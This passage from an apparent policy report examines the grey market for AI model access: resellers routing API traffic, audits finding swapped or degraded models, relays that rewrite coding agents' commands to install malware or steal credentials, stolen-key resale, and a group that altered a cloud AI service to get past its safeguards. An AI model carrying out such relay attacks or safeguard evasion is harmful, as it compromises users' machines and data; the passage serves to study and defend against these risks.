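Relays also buy access from each other. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) repeats an example from the full text of Liu and colleagues' study, in which a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The reseller gets its keys from a larger supplier, which sends the requests through OpenRouter to the company that hosts the model. All four can read the developer's prompts, but the developer knows only about the reseller. Even an honest reseller may not know who handles the data further along.

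Setting up a relay takes little skill because the software is free. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 relays they identified ran on open-source programs, mainly One API and its offshoot New API. Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, calls both legitimate products, useful to anyone who wants to spread requests over several keys. SOCRadar, a security company, reports that Mandiant researchers have named another such program, a relay for Claude, as a tool of a known hacking group. A relay operator's main problem is finding cheap accounts to connect to the software.

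### Prices and profits in China

Chinese relays usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that officially cost $1. A dollar is worth about seven yuan, so the discount is roughly 86%. Qian gives a typical range of 70–90%. SOCRadar found an even cheaper offer from a project that advertised $1 of credit for 0.2 yuan, or about three US cents.

Many of the customers seem to be ordinary people. For an earlier article, *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, Qian looked through Taobao in the spring of 2025. The most popular seller of Claude access had made more than 50,000 sales, including 7,000 to returning customers. Judging by the reviews, many buyers were computing students, some of whom credited Claude with getting them through their courses. Many sellers had previously sold discounted game accounts, and one disguised its Claude listings as rings and necklaces.

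The relay is one business in a longer chain. Other people register accounts in bulk or supply foreign phone numbers and payment cards, and small resellers buy access from the relay and find their own customers. Few operators run the whole chain, so an AI company that shuts down one relay leaves the relay's suppliers and customers in place.

Qian describes three ways relays make money, which Chinese developers call "one fish, three meals". The first is to get access for less than they charge for it. New Anthropic accounts come with $5 of free credit, so registering a thousand accounts yields $5,000 of credit to resell. Relays also buy other people's unused allowances, exploit discounts for companies and universities, and divide a single $200 monthly subscription among several customers. The subscription has a flat price, so a heavy user can get far more from it than $200 would buy at the API's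 price per token.

Okta, a company that sells login software, found a service called Poison Claude that said it could charge 5–15% of the official price because it pooled accounts with free credit from Amazon's cloud. A configuration mistake let anyone see that it had 881 users. A similar service, Ecomagent, claimed to use credit intended for startups. Its documentation showed a reply that appeared to come from Google's cloud, but Okta's test produced no such replies, so the real source of its model access is unclear.

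The second way is to give customers less than they pay for. A relay can supply a cheaper model under an expensive model's name, or make customers use more tokens. The extra token use may be accidental. AI companies charge much less for text that the same account has sent recently, because they can reuse some of the earlier processing. A relay that moves a customer between accounts loses this discount, so the customer pays full price each time.

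The third way is to sell logs of customers' conversations, but the evidence that relays do this is weak. The logs would be valuable because a coding agent's log contains a real engineering problem, the model's attempts to solve it, and often a solution that a person has checked. A developer could use it to train another model, which is a form of distillation. Several Chinese developers say that relays offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Some also warn that a relay could use what it knows for fraud or blackmail.

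Qian could not verify these claims. Collections of Claude's reasoning circulate on Hugging Face without a clear source. They might come from relays, but people could also have compiled them from their own conversations. Qian later writes that users' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets", but this evidence doesn't establish that.

Qian also argues that a relay can't charge as little as 5–10% of the official price unless it sells logs. Poison Claude may be a counterexample, since free credit could explain its prices. Its operator might also sell logs, and customers would have no way of knowing.

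The US government has mostly discussed relays in connection with distillation. In April 2026 a White House memo accused Chinese entities of copying American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported a single network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Qian doesn't dispute that some laboratories do this, but considers them a small part of a market that mostly serves students, academics, tech workers and hobbyists.

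### Whether customers get the model they pay for

Zhang and colleagues came across relays by reading researchers' code. Of 92 projects from two 2024 conferences that used a model's API, 21 sent requests to a relay. They then searched GitHub for the relays' addresses and found 17 relays used in 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the end of the audit.

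In late 2025, the researchers tested eight models at each of three popular relays, for a total of 24 combinations. To check which model was answering, they used a "fingerprinting" program that sends a fixed set of questions, measures how closely the replies resemble those of each model on a reference list, and picks the closest match. Eleven of the 24 combinations (45.83%) matched the wrong model. Another three matched the right one, but their replies were unusually different from the official ones.

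Chance can't explain this result. When Zhang and colleagues tried the program on endpoints they had built themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest ones and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest combinations would produce less than one false alarm on average. But the 11 mismatches don't all look like cheating:

| Model the relay advertised | Closest match | Number of relays |
|---|---|---|
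| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A specific version of the same model | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
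| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |

In six cases the match was a weaker model, which is what a dishonest seller would supply. In four it was a larger or newer one. A seller with plenty of access to the better model might supply it, but this wouldn't usually save money.

The program can also name the wrong substitute. On competition mathematics problems, the two relays whose GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. A model that small would normally do far worse. The relays may have been running a stronger model that wasn't on the reference list, in which case the program would still have picked the closest listed model. A mismatch is therefore good evidence that a relay's service differs from the official one, but weaker evidence of which model the relay is running.

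A correct fingerprint match also doesn't show that the customer is getting the full product. In the audit's most widely quoted result, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on medical exam questions through Google and about 37% through the relays. On legal questions, its scores through the relays were 40 to 43 points below the official one. Yet it passed the fingerprint test at all three relays. The researchers tested only those three and found no evidence of a swap in this case, although Qian cites the medical result as an example of model swapping and attributes it to an audit of 17 relays.

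Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays may have reduced how much the model reasoned before answering, to save money. The three relays scored almost identically, so they may have shared a supplier or handled some setting in the test differently from Google. The cause is unknown, but a student who used one of these relays to prepare for a medical exam would have been badly misled.

The results also matter for AI safety research. On one set of jailbreak attempts, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash got a harmfulness score of 0.90, while the relays' versions got about 0.67. Someone who tested the model through a relay would have concluded it was safer than it really was.

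*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, at 20 relays. The researchers asked 25 questions, five times each, that the official model usually got right and cheaper models usually got wrong. Nine relays did significantly worse than the official service on at least one of the two models. At the worst relay, Opus 5 got 41% right, compared with 100% through Anthropic.

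Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price failed, compared with two of the other ten. With so few relays, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and accuracy in their 24 combinations. A low price may be a warning sign, but relays that charge the full price can also fail.

A relay that passes the test once may also fail it later. Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Six of the nine relays failed again, and two that had passed now failed. One of those two charged the official price. Some of its answers to a question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature were correct, but others said the prize had not yet been awarded. This could mean the relay was sending some of its requests to an older model.

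Relays that only occasionally substitute another model are hard to catch. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family. Their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time, compared with 78% when the relay replaced half of the answers.

Five relays also counted between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. For one question that OpenAI counted as 36 tokens, three relays counted about 4,400. The relays may have added long hidden instructions or inflated the count. Wu and colleagues could check the bill at only one of the five, and it charged for the extra tokens.

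That relay counted 4,224 of the tokens as recently sent text, which is much cheaper. The other 194 or so were still more than five times the official count of 36, enough to cancel an 80% discount on the input for such a short question. A fixed addition of this size would hardly matter in a long coding session, where the requests are much bigger.

### Relays that attack their customers

A dishonest relay can do more damage when the customer uses a coding agent, because the agent runs the commands in the model's replies. If a reply contains a command to download an installer from a well-known site, the relay can replace the address with an attacker's and leave the rest of the reply unchanged. The agent then installs malware with all the permissions the customer has given it.

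Liu and colleagues looked for such attacks at 28 relays they had paid for, mostly through Chinese marketplaces, and 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, the researchers ran a coding agent through each relay on an isolated computer, let it execute every command that came back, and watched for suspicious activity. They also sent canary credentials for Amazon's cloud through the relays, along with the key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50.

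One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Someone other than the researchers used the Amazon credentials sent through 17 of the free relays, and one free relay emptied the wallet.

Two of the nine tried to avoid detection. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval, and only in projects written in the programming languages Rust or Go. A customer who tried either relay for a few minutes would probably have found nothing wrong. Other relays may have had triggers that the researchers never set off, so the true number could be higher than nine.

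The count of 17 may be too high, because the thief could have been a supplier further along the chain, which would make the relay careless about its suppliers but not dishonest. It may also be too low, because the test couldn't detect an operator who copied the credentials and kept them for later.

Paying for access doesn't clearly make it safer. None of the 28 paid relays used the stolen credentials, but if paid relays did so as often as free ones, a sample of 28 would still contain none about 30% of the time. The one case of malicious code among them is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 18%.

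The sample consisted mostly of relays from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran one of two open-source programs. The study didn't cover invitation-only relays or services for large companies. It also counted every relay equally, even though one popular relay that stole keys would do more harm than 17 that hardly anyone used, so the results don't show what share of customers is at risk.

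Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 replies from their 20 relays. This is consistent with the earlier study by Liu and colleagues, in which 2% of free relays inserted malicious code. At that rate, a sample of 20 would include no malicious relays about two-thirds of the time. Wu and colleagues also chose English-language services that accepted cards or PayPal. Because they asked separate questions and didn't execute anything, they might have missed attacks aimed at autonomous agents.

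Criminals can also attack honest relays. In March 2026 they released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program many companies use to run their own relays. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), these versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. LiteLLM's developers later fixed a separate flaw that let any user of a relay make it send its own keys to an outside server. A company that runs its own relay avoids dishonest operators but must still keep the software secure.

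### What the decoys received

Liu and colleagues also set up poorly protected relays as decoys on 20 web domains and another 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts, and operators of real relays soon began using them to supply their own customers.

Those customers did not know that researchers were now handling their requests. The decoys processed about 2 billion tokens. The traffic included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 398 projects or computers, and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, or 91%, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, a setting known as "YOLO mode". Anyone else handling this traffic could have run almost any command on those users' machines. The researchers kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers.

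This is the best evidence that the long chains Crosley describes exist in practice, and that a customer's data can end up with a stranger. The 91% figure shouldn't be applied to programmers in general, or even to all relay customers, because it comes from people whose requests happened to pass through a few dozen insecure servers. People who choose a very cheap relay may also be unusually relaxed about approvals.

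### Stolen keys

Security researchers call the theft of access to hosted models "LLMjacking" or "token jacking". Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the practice to May 2024 and says it has since grown into an underground marketplace. Relays make stolen API keys easy to sell, because a key can go straight into a relay's pool.

Unit 42's *Token Jacking* describes cases in which attackers found an accidentally exposed key and connected it to a relay within minutes. The owners incurred nearly $1 million in charges before they discovered and stopped the theft. According to Unit 42, a relay can make tens of millions of requests a day.

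Criminals also get keys from infostealers, so some people who download cracked software probably end up supplying this market. In August 2026, a seller on Telegram gave away data from 5,871 infected computers to attract subscribers. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined that data. One victim had downloaded an infected copy of the game Hearts of Iron IV, and the malware had copied the login data for a ChatGPT account.

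The batch contained 24 working API keys for AI services. It also contained 561 Anthropic login tokens from 404 of the computers, about 7%, but only 164 of the tokens had not expired. Okta did not try to log in with the tokens, and some accounts would have had other protections.

Okta's conclusion that a majority of the computers had AI-related tokens is misleading because it depends on counting Google's tokens, which were on 71% of the machines and also give access to Gmail and Google's other services. The data is better evidence that infostealers collect AI accounts along with everything else than that thieves infect computers to get them. It also came from a free sample, and sellers may keep their most valuable data for paying customers.

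### What people do with stolen access

To find out what happens to a stolen key, Liu and colleagues leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in chat groups popular with relay operators. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. The traffic included at least seven Codex sessions, so some of it came from people writing software. They may have paid a relay without knowing that it used a leaked key.

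The researchers couldn't always tell whether a relay operator or someone else was using the key. They also leaked it where relay operators would see it, so the result doesn't show how criminals use keys they steal for themselves.

According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, a group the company calls Storm-2139 collected customers' keys exposed on public sites, including keys for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The group altered the service to get past its safeguards and resold the stolen access with detailed instructions for making prohibited content. Buyers used it to create sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

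The group combined the functions of a relay service and a jailbreak wrapper. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted them and sold access at several price levels, and customers made the images. Microsoft's customers risked being billed for the computing, but refunding them wouldn't repair the harm to the people in the images.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court, which let it seize a website the group depended on. After the case became public in January, group members argued online about who the defendants were, and some posted personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft then named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

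One email to the lawyers claimed that a related service had more than 3,500 users and might have stolen millions of dollars' worth of access. Microsoft thinks several of the emails came from members trying to blame each other, so the numbers may be invented. The seizure evidently disrupted the group, but Microsoft hasn't shown whether the group's customers stopped making the images or found another supplier.

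### Who pays

The published bills range from a nuisance to a threat to the victim's survival:

| Who received the bill | Charges | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An organization whose key reached a relay | Nearly $1 million | Unit 42 |
| An organization that tests AI | $600,000 in credits | Okta |
| A three-person development team in Mexico | Over $82,000 in 48 hours | KPMG |
| A software architect | $25,000 | Okta |

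The Mexican team normally spent $180 a month, so its bill for two days equaled about 38 years of ordinary use. KPMG notes that one of Google's default settings may have made matters worse. The setting can allow old keys, which developers had safely published for services such as Maps, to run expensive AI models.

A thief usually earns much less than the victim loses. If a relay sold $82,000 worth of access at 70–90% below the official price, it would take in between $8,200 and $24,600.

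These cases reached the news because the bills were large, so they can't be used to estimate an average loss. The reported amounts are also charges rather than final losses, since a cloud company can cancel part of a fraudulent bill and absorb the cost. Business Standard (2026), which reported on another case in August, notes that the account's owner may end up paying for every request the thief makes.

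AI and cloud companies also pay for the free credit that relays collect. Okta counted more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts over three years at one AI video company that offered a free trial. Some sellers also cheat buyers. One seller, already banned from a criminal forum for fraud, asked $40 for an account with the same company and falsely promised that it would become a paid membership when the trial ended.

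People who pass identity checks on a relay's behalf may face consequences much later. Sellers sometimes use real people for these checks, and sometimes forged documents or AI-generated faces. Qian describes agents recruiting people in Africa and Latin America, but the account is based on informal conversations and desk research, so it is unclear how common this is. An earlier trade involving Worldcoin, a project that verifies people by scanning their eyes, is better documented. Traders obtained scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for less than $30 each.

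Someone who sells a scan of their face can't change their face afterward, the way they could change a stolen password. Qian warns that buyers could use the scan to open fraudulent bank accounts, invent an employment record or make a fake video.

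## What happens when access is tightened or loosened

People who buy from relays or download uncensored models have already left the official services, so studying them can't show how many would have stayed if access had been easier. Researchers can learn more by looking at what people do before and after a restriction changes, and comparing them with people the change affected less or not at all. Little research of this kind exists on AI. The best data comes instead from blocks on pirate film sites in Britain and pornography sites in the United States.

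### Getting around a block

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, citing privacy concerns. Italians could get around the block with a VPN (virtual private network), which sends a user's traffic through a server in another country so that the user appears to be there.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block. On the first working day, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points above that estimate, on an index from 0 to 100. Over the working week, they averaged about 21 points above it. Some Italians also turned to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for firewalls to identify, rose by roughly 10%, while use of the ordinary ones hardly changed.

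The rise in searches faded within days, although the block lasted until late April. People who had found a VPN had no need to search again, so the drop doesn't mean they had given up. *Beyond Code* (2025) also found that VPN searches rose during the block and returned to their earlier level once Italy lifted it. Neither study could count how many people used a VPN to reach ChatGPT.

Those who did were using the official product, not a riskier copy. Some programmers may instead have relied on GitHub Copilot, a coding tool the block didn't affect, and that wouldn't show up in VPN searches.

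Researchers disagree about how much the block affected Italian programmers' work. In the 2023 paper, developers who listed an employer or other organization were about half as likely as usual to release new software during the first two working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that paper with a larger study of 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. Over four working days, they found no clear change in overall output, and less experienced Italians did slightly more work than before. *Beyond Code* estimates an 8.7% fall in productivity. Because these estimates differ so much, they are a poor guide to how much lawful use people lose when a government blocks a chatbot.

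The American data shows more fully what people do instead. Since 2023, twenty-five states have required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone, including adults, in all but two of those states. Its biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from about 555,000 computers and phones belonging to adults. The laws took effect at different times, so the researchers could compare each state with others where Pornhub was still open, from 16 weeks before it closed to eight weeks after. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular sites:

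- about 50 were on sites that never restricted access
- 30 continued on the restricted sites, apparently through VPNs
- 10 moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones
- 10 stopped

The restrictions therefore affected only about half of the hours, and people still spent about 60% of those on the restricted sites by evading the block. The researchers couldn't see whether a device was using a VPN, so they inferred this from the time people still spent on those sites. That time could include a few visitors who had proved their age or were reading the notice that the site was closed.

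The effect hadn't worn off by the end of the eight-week study. Total time on adult sites was down about 3% in the first month and 8% in the second. But drinking under Prohibition took several years to recover, so eight weeks may be too short to show the lasting effect. The records also left out private browsing and came mostly from computers, although people mainly watch pornography on phones. None of the devices belonged to minors, whom the laws were meant to protect.

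### Moving to another supplier

Most of the browsing time that left restricted sites went to XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to sites outside the top 25. This counts against the idea that restriction drives people to obscure and dangerous suppliers, at least when a well-known one stays open. The researchers didn't measure malware, so they can't say whether XVideos and XNXX were riskier than Pornhub.

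*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effects of the age-verification laws from Google searches. After three months, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for a large rival that didn't comply had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. Each percentage is measured from a different starting level, so the rival's rise didn't necessarily offset the complying site's fall.

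Google also locates searches by IP address, so when a Texan searches for Pornhub through a VPN server in another state, the search is counted in that state. The 51% therefore probably overstates how many people lost interest. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem because they knew where each device's owner lived.

In 2012, British courts ordered internet providers with 98% of the market to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) followed a panel of internet users for three months before the block and three months after. Almost everyone in Britain faced the same block, so the study compared heavy users of the site with people who had hardly used it. Visits to The Pirate Bay fell by 80–95%. The heavy users then visited VPN sites and other torrent sites more often,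 and their use of paid streaming services showed no lasting increase.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face imposed an even narrower restriction by removing a single model, a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for cyberattacks, which the site's rules forbid. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other uploaders were also advertising models for attacks. The company didn't answer questions about why it had removed only one model. Nobody has published data on what that model's users did next, but they could have found a replacement on the same site in minutes.

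A much larger set of models disappeared when the account Triangle104 vanished from Hugging Face. It had been the second-largest repackager of uncensored models, with 936 copies, or 11% of those 10a Labs counted. The owner may have deleted them, so this wasn't necessarily enforcement.

The originals belonged to other accounts, and anyone who wanted a deleted copy could make another or ask a different repackager for one, so the loss may have been little more than an inconvenience. A researcher could check this by counting how many of the 936 copies still have an equivalent elsewhere. If downloads of those equivalents rose after the account vanished, relative to downloads of models the account had never copied, users had probably just switched accounts.

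Pornhub once made a much broader removal, deleting every video from unverified uploaders. Madio and colleagues found that this sent visitors to competing sites, according to a summary by Brown and colleagues. If a model hub deleted all of its uncensored models, its users might likewise move to hubs that kept theirs.

### Moving to a lawful service

British courts ordered internet providers to block another 19 pirate sites in November 2013 and 53 more a year later. This time, some of the affected users turned to paid streaming services such as Netflix. Danaher and colleagues estimate that the 2013 blocks increased visits to these services by 8% among people who had used the blocked sites, and that the 2014 blocks increased them by 7–12%.

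The researchers had 2014 records for 24,620 people. Use of paid services rose by an extra 1.04% for each monthly visit a person had made to the blocked sites, or about 11% for someone who had made ten visits a month. The researchers also estimate that the blocks raised the chance of subscribing by 1.1–1.5 percentage points among affected people who didn't already have a subscription.

The 7–12% increase is modest, about one extra visit per person every four to six months. The 122 heaviest users of the blocked sites cut their visits to them from 85 a month to 16, but their visits to paid services rose only from one to three, so most of the lost piracy didn't become paid viewing. Some of the fall in piracy would probably have happened anyway, because people tend to slow down after an unusually busy three months.

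The 2013 blocks increased visits to both paid services and VPN sites, although VPN visits started from a very low level. The 2014 blocks had no clear effect on visits to VPN sites.

Danaher and colleagues think blocking many sites worked better because it left people with fewer alternatives they already knew and trusted. In 2013, visits fell at the remaining sites that stored pirated files. Some of the blocked sites had listed links to those files, so the files had become harder to find. Visits to the remaining torrent sites did not fall, as they should have if the blocks had frightened people away from piracy in general.

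Paid streaming also became much more common in Britain between 2012 and 2014. Netflix had opened there only four months before the Pirate Bay block. Better legal services might explain part of the difference, and the study can't separate their effect from that of the number of sites blocked. The researchers' group at Carnegie Mellon also received donations from the film industry's trade association, which wants governments to block pirate sites. The researchers say the association had no control over the work.

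The British results also can't show how much cheap legal services would reduce piracy on their own, because each increase in paid viewing followed a block. A low price isn't always enough, since some people pirated a bundle of games they could have bought for one cent. A fair test would need a legal service to open in some countries before others, with no change in enforcement. An AI company could provide such a test by introducing a cheap plan in one country, if researchers tracked the use of relays and cracked clients there and in neighboring countries.

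### When restrictions weaken

The effects of a restriction can disappear when enforcement weakens. According to a summary by Danaher and colleagues, a Swedish law against file-sharing raised music sales by 36% for six months. Sales then returned to normal as enforcement weakened.

People given access may also not use it. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe an experiment by Chen and Yang, who gave Chinese internet users tools for getting past censorship. The tools alone didn't increase demand for uncensored news. Users read more of it only when the researchers also encouraged them to.

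That experiment concerned news, whereas many Chinese programmers already want Claude. But if Anthropic opened official access in China, some might keep using relays because they would still be cheaper.

### Anthropic's restrictions on China

Nobody can yet say whether Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 or its identity checks of April 2026 reduced the use of Claude in China. Qian found steep relay discounts in 2026, after both changes, but gives no comparable series of prices or sales from before them. The low prices suggest that suppliers could still get plenty of accounts. The market predates both changes, since Claude access was already selling well on Taobao in spring 2025.

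Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and Qian hints that much of this came from people in mainland China. She used a VPN to reach Claude from the mainland through Singapore without triggering an identity check. But Singapore also has many technology companies entitled to use Claude, so its total can't be used to count people evading the restrictions.

Researchers may be able to get better data from lists published by Chinese developers, which rank relays by current price and reliability. They could save the lists every day and compare prices for Claude with prices for models whose makers hadn't changed their rules. The rules that took effect on 12 November 2026 would be a good change to study this way. Researchers would also have to test the quality of the answers, because a relay that runs short of Claude accounts can supply a weaker model at the same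 price.

### What predicts where people go

Three conditions seem to matter most: whether a lawful substitute exists, how hard the restriction is to evade, and how many suppliers it covers.

| Restriction | Lawful substitute | Easiest way to evade | Coverage | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy blocks ChatGPT, 2023 | GitHub Copilot, for programming only | VPN | One service | Searches for VPNs |
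| Britain blocks The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Paid streaming, still new | Other pirate sites | One site | More visits to other torrent sites and VPN sites |
| Britain blocks 19 and then 53 sites, 2013–14 | Paid streaming, better established | Lesser-known pirate sites | Many sites | Some move to paid streaming |
| Pornhub closes in US states, from 2023 | Sites that check ages | VPN or a famous rival | About half of viewing time | VPN use, with some switching and stopping |
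| Hugging Face removes one model, 2026 | Official models | Another altered model | One model | Unknown |

With so few cases, these conditions are a plausible explanation, not a tested rule. They can also conflict. Italians could still use Copilot for programming, but searches for VPNs jumped anyway, perhaps because Copilot couldn't replace ChatGPT for other tasks. Broad coverage may do little where evasion is easy, because a single VPN gets around every location-based block.

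### Applying the results to AI

Britain's blocks on pirate sites are a reasonable comparison for removals from model hubs. In both cases, people want a free file and can look for it elsewhere, so deleting one model should have about as little effect as blocking one pirate site. Broad removal of models might achieve less than broad blocking of pirate sites did, because people who have downloaded a model can keep using it for years and upload it elsewhere, while people who watch pirated films have to keep finding new ones.

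Shutting down a site that stores pirated files can do more than shutting down sites that link to them. In the studies that Danaher and colleagues review, digital revenues from Hollywood films rose by 6.5–8.5% because Megaupload, which stored an enormous collection of pirated files, was shut down. Shutting down the German linking site Kino.to led only to new linking sites. A company controls the only source of an AI model it hosts, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can share copies of it.

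The VPN results are harder to apply to Anthropic's restrictions. Italy and Pornhub mainly blocked people by location, whereas Anthropic can also require a foreign phone number, a foreign credit card and an identity document. These checks probably stop some people who could otherwise have gained access with just a VPN. Those who persist may have to use a relay, despite its risks.

Stricter checks could therefore divert fewer people but put each of them at greater risk. Suppose checks cut the number of people who evade a ban from 10,000 to 4,000, but raise each evader's chance of having an account or computer compromised from 1% to 3%. The number of victims would rise from 100 to 120.

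These cases all differ a lot from a refusal because a block removes a whole service, while a user who gets a refusal can still rephrase the question. Kireyev's comparison of near-identical prompts is better evidence about refusals, although it couldn't show what people did after they left.

The results also provide little evidence about whether criminals would switch to other services. Brown and colleagues measured what adults in general did with their viewing time, and an attacker may be willing to put in far more effort than someone looking for a video. If 20% of ordinary use stops after a restriction, the share of planned attacks that stops could be much smaller. It could also be larger if the attackers are novices who depend on one service.

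None of these studies recorded infections, so they can't show whether the people who moved to another site or a VPN ended up with more malware. Researchers could measure this by running monitoring software like Telang's on home computers before and after a large site block or hub removal.

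## Policy choices and what each would cost

AI companies, model hubs and governments can try to keep ordinary users on the official services or act against the unofficial ones. Almost every option improves one term of the net-benefit formula and worsens another.

### Fewer needless refusals

An AI company could answer more of the harmless requests its models now refuse, and offer separate modes for adult fiction and professional work. This would reduce C, the value of the lawful use people lose, and probably D, the number of users diverted. OpenAI acknowledges in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that its safeguards may get in the way of security professionals while it adjusts them. Anthropic says in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that anyone can use Claude to find flaws in their own code, but that its filters may interrupt someone analyzing malware.

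Looser rules may also allow misuse, because a person who wants working malware can claim to be a novelist or a student. The extra harm depends largely on s, the substitution rate. In the invented example that illustrated the formula, if looser rules let through 100 of the 1,000 misusers, the extra harm is $200,000 if 60% of them could have found a substitute anyway, and $50,000 if 90% could. So relaxing a rule adds little harm where free uncensored models already do the job, as they do for erotic stories, but relaxing a rule on biological weapons could add a great deal.

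Another drawback of an adult mode is that the company has to check ages. When American states required pornography sites to do this, some viewing moved to sites that ignored the law. People who run a model at home for privacy probably won't come back to a service that asks for a photo of their passport.

### Verified access for professionals

A company can also relax its rules only for people whose identity and work it has checked. If the checks work, this reduces C and D without letting in many misusers.

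OpenAI started its cyber defense program in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it gave members GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can examine compiled software for malware or flaws without the source code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes the model as less likely to refuse legitimate security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from limiting what models can do to verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

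Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a much smaller group of selected organizations in April. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and plans to widen a separate verification program. That program has had three tiers since October. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*, the upper two are open only to organizations with API or Enterprise accounts.

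| Tier | Who can apply | What Anthropic requires |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations, and individuals on a paid plan | Proof of identity and a description of the security work |
| Red Team Access | Organizations only | The same, with stricter security controls |
| Specialized Access | Organizations only | An in-depth review in collaboration with the US government |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.1, so an independent researcher can now apply for access to a successor to the model that only selected organizations could use in April.

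Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days. Hugging Face's staff, who turned to GLM-5.2 while investigating a break-in, could hardly have waited that long, so a security team would need to apply before an emergency. The program also normally requires members to let Anthropic retain their data to monitor for misuse, so a firm whose logs contain stolen passwords may still prefer a model on its own servers.

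Identity checks make misuse easier to trace, but they also give criminals verified accounts to sell. A verified account is much closer to what criminal AI services advertise than what most of them deliver, so a thief could probably charge more for it than for an ordinary account. If criminals pay a recruit to pass the check, the name on the account will lead investigators to the recruit.

Anthropic has tried to make stolen access less valuable. API keys for Defense Access now expire after seven days, and members must stop using them altogether by 15 December 2026. Members must also adopt phishing-resistant login. A week is still long enough for a thief to do damage, since Unit 42 found attackers connecting exposed keys to relays within minutes.

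Some honest people will still be denied access. Anthropic may reject applicants if it can't confirm who they are, or if it sees a risk that someone could force them to hand over access. A capable researcher in an unsupported country may still have to choose between a relay and an open-weight model.

### More countries and lower prices

Looser refusals don't help a student in Shanghai who can't get a Claude account. If Anthropic sold accounts there, D would fall. T, the harm to third parties, would probably fall too, because relays with fewer customers would need fewer stolen keys and recruited faces.

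The main objection is national security. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China repeats the charge that Chinese developers have used fraudulent accounts to copy American models. With official access, they would no longer need the fraud. But the alleged copying took place while the restrictions were in force, so the restrictions have at best made copying slower or more expensive. Anthropic could compromise by selling individual plans with low usage limits while still barring companies. A student would get enough for coursework, but a developer with 20,000 accounts could still collect a lot of data.

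Legitimate sellers can't cut prices enough to match a competitor that pays nothing for its supply. Chinese relays usually charge about 14 cents for a dollar's worth of tokens, so even at half price the official product would cost three and a half times as much. Some customers would still pay more for a service that doesn't swap models or read their files, but nobody has measured how many.

Relays could exploit a discount for poorer countries by buying accounts there and reselling them elsewhere. Anthropic could raise the relays' costs by ending the $5 credit for new accounts, but honest newcomers would lose their free trial.

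### Hub rules and repackagers

According to NPR, the International AI Safety Report notes that hubs can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. This should make such models harder to get for people who can't alter a model themselves.

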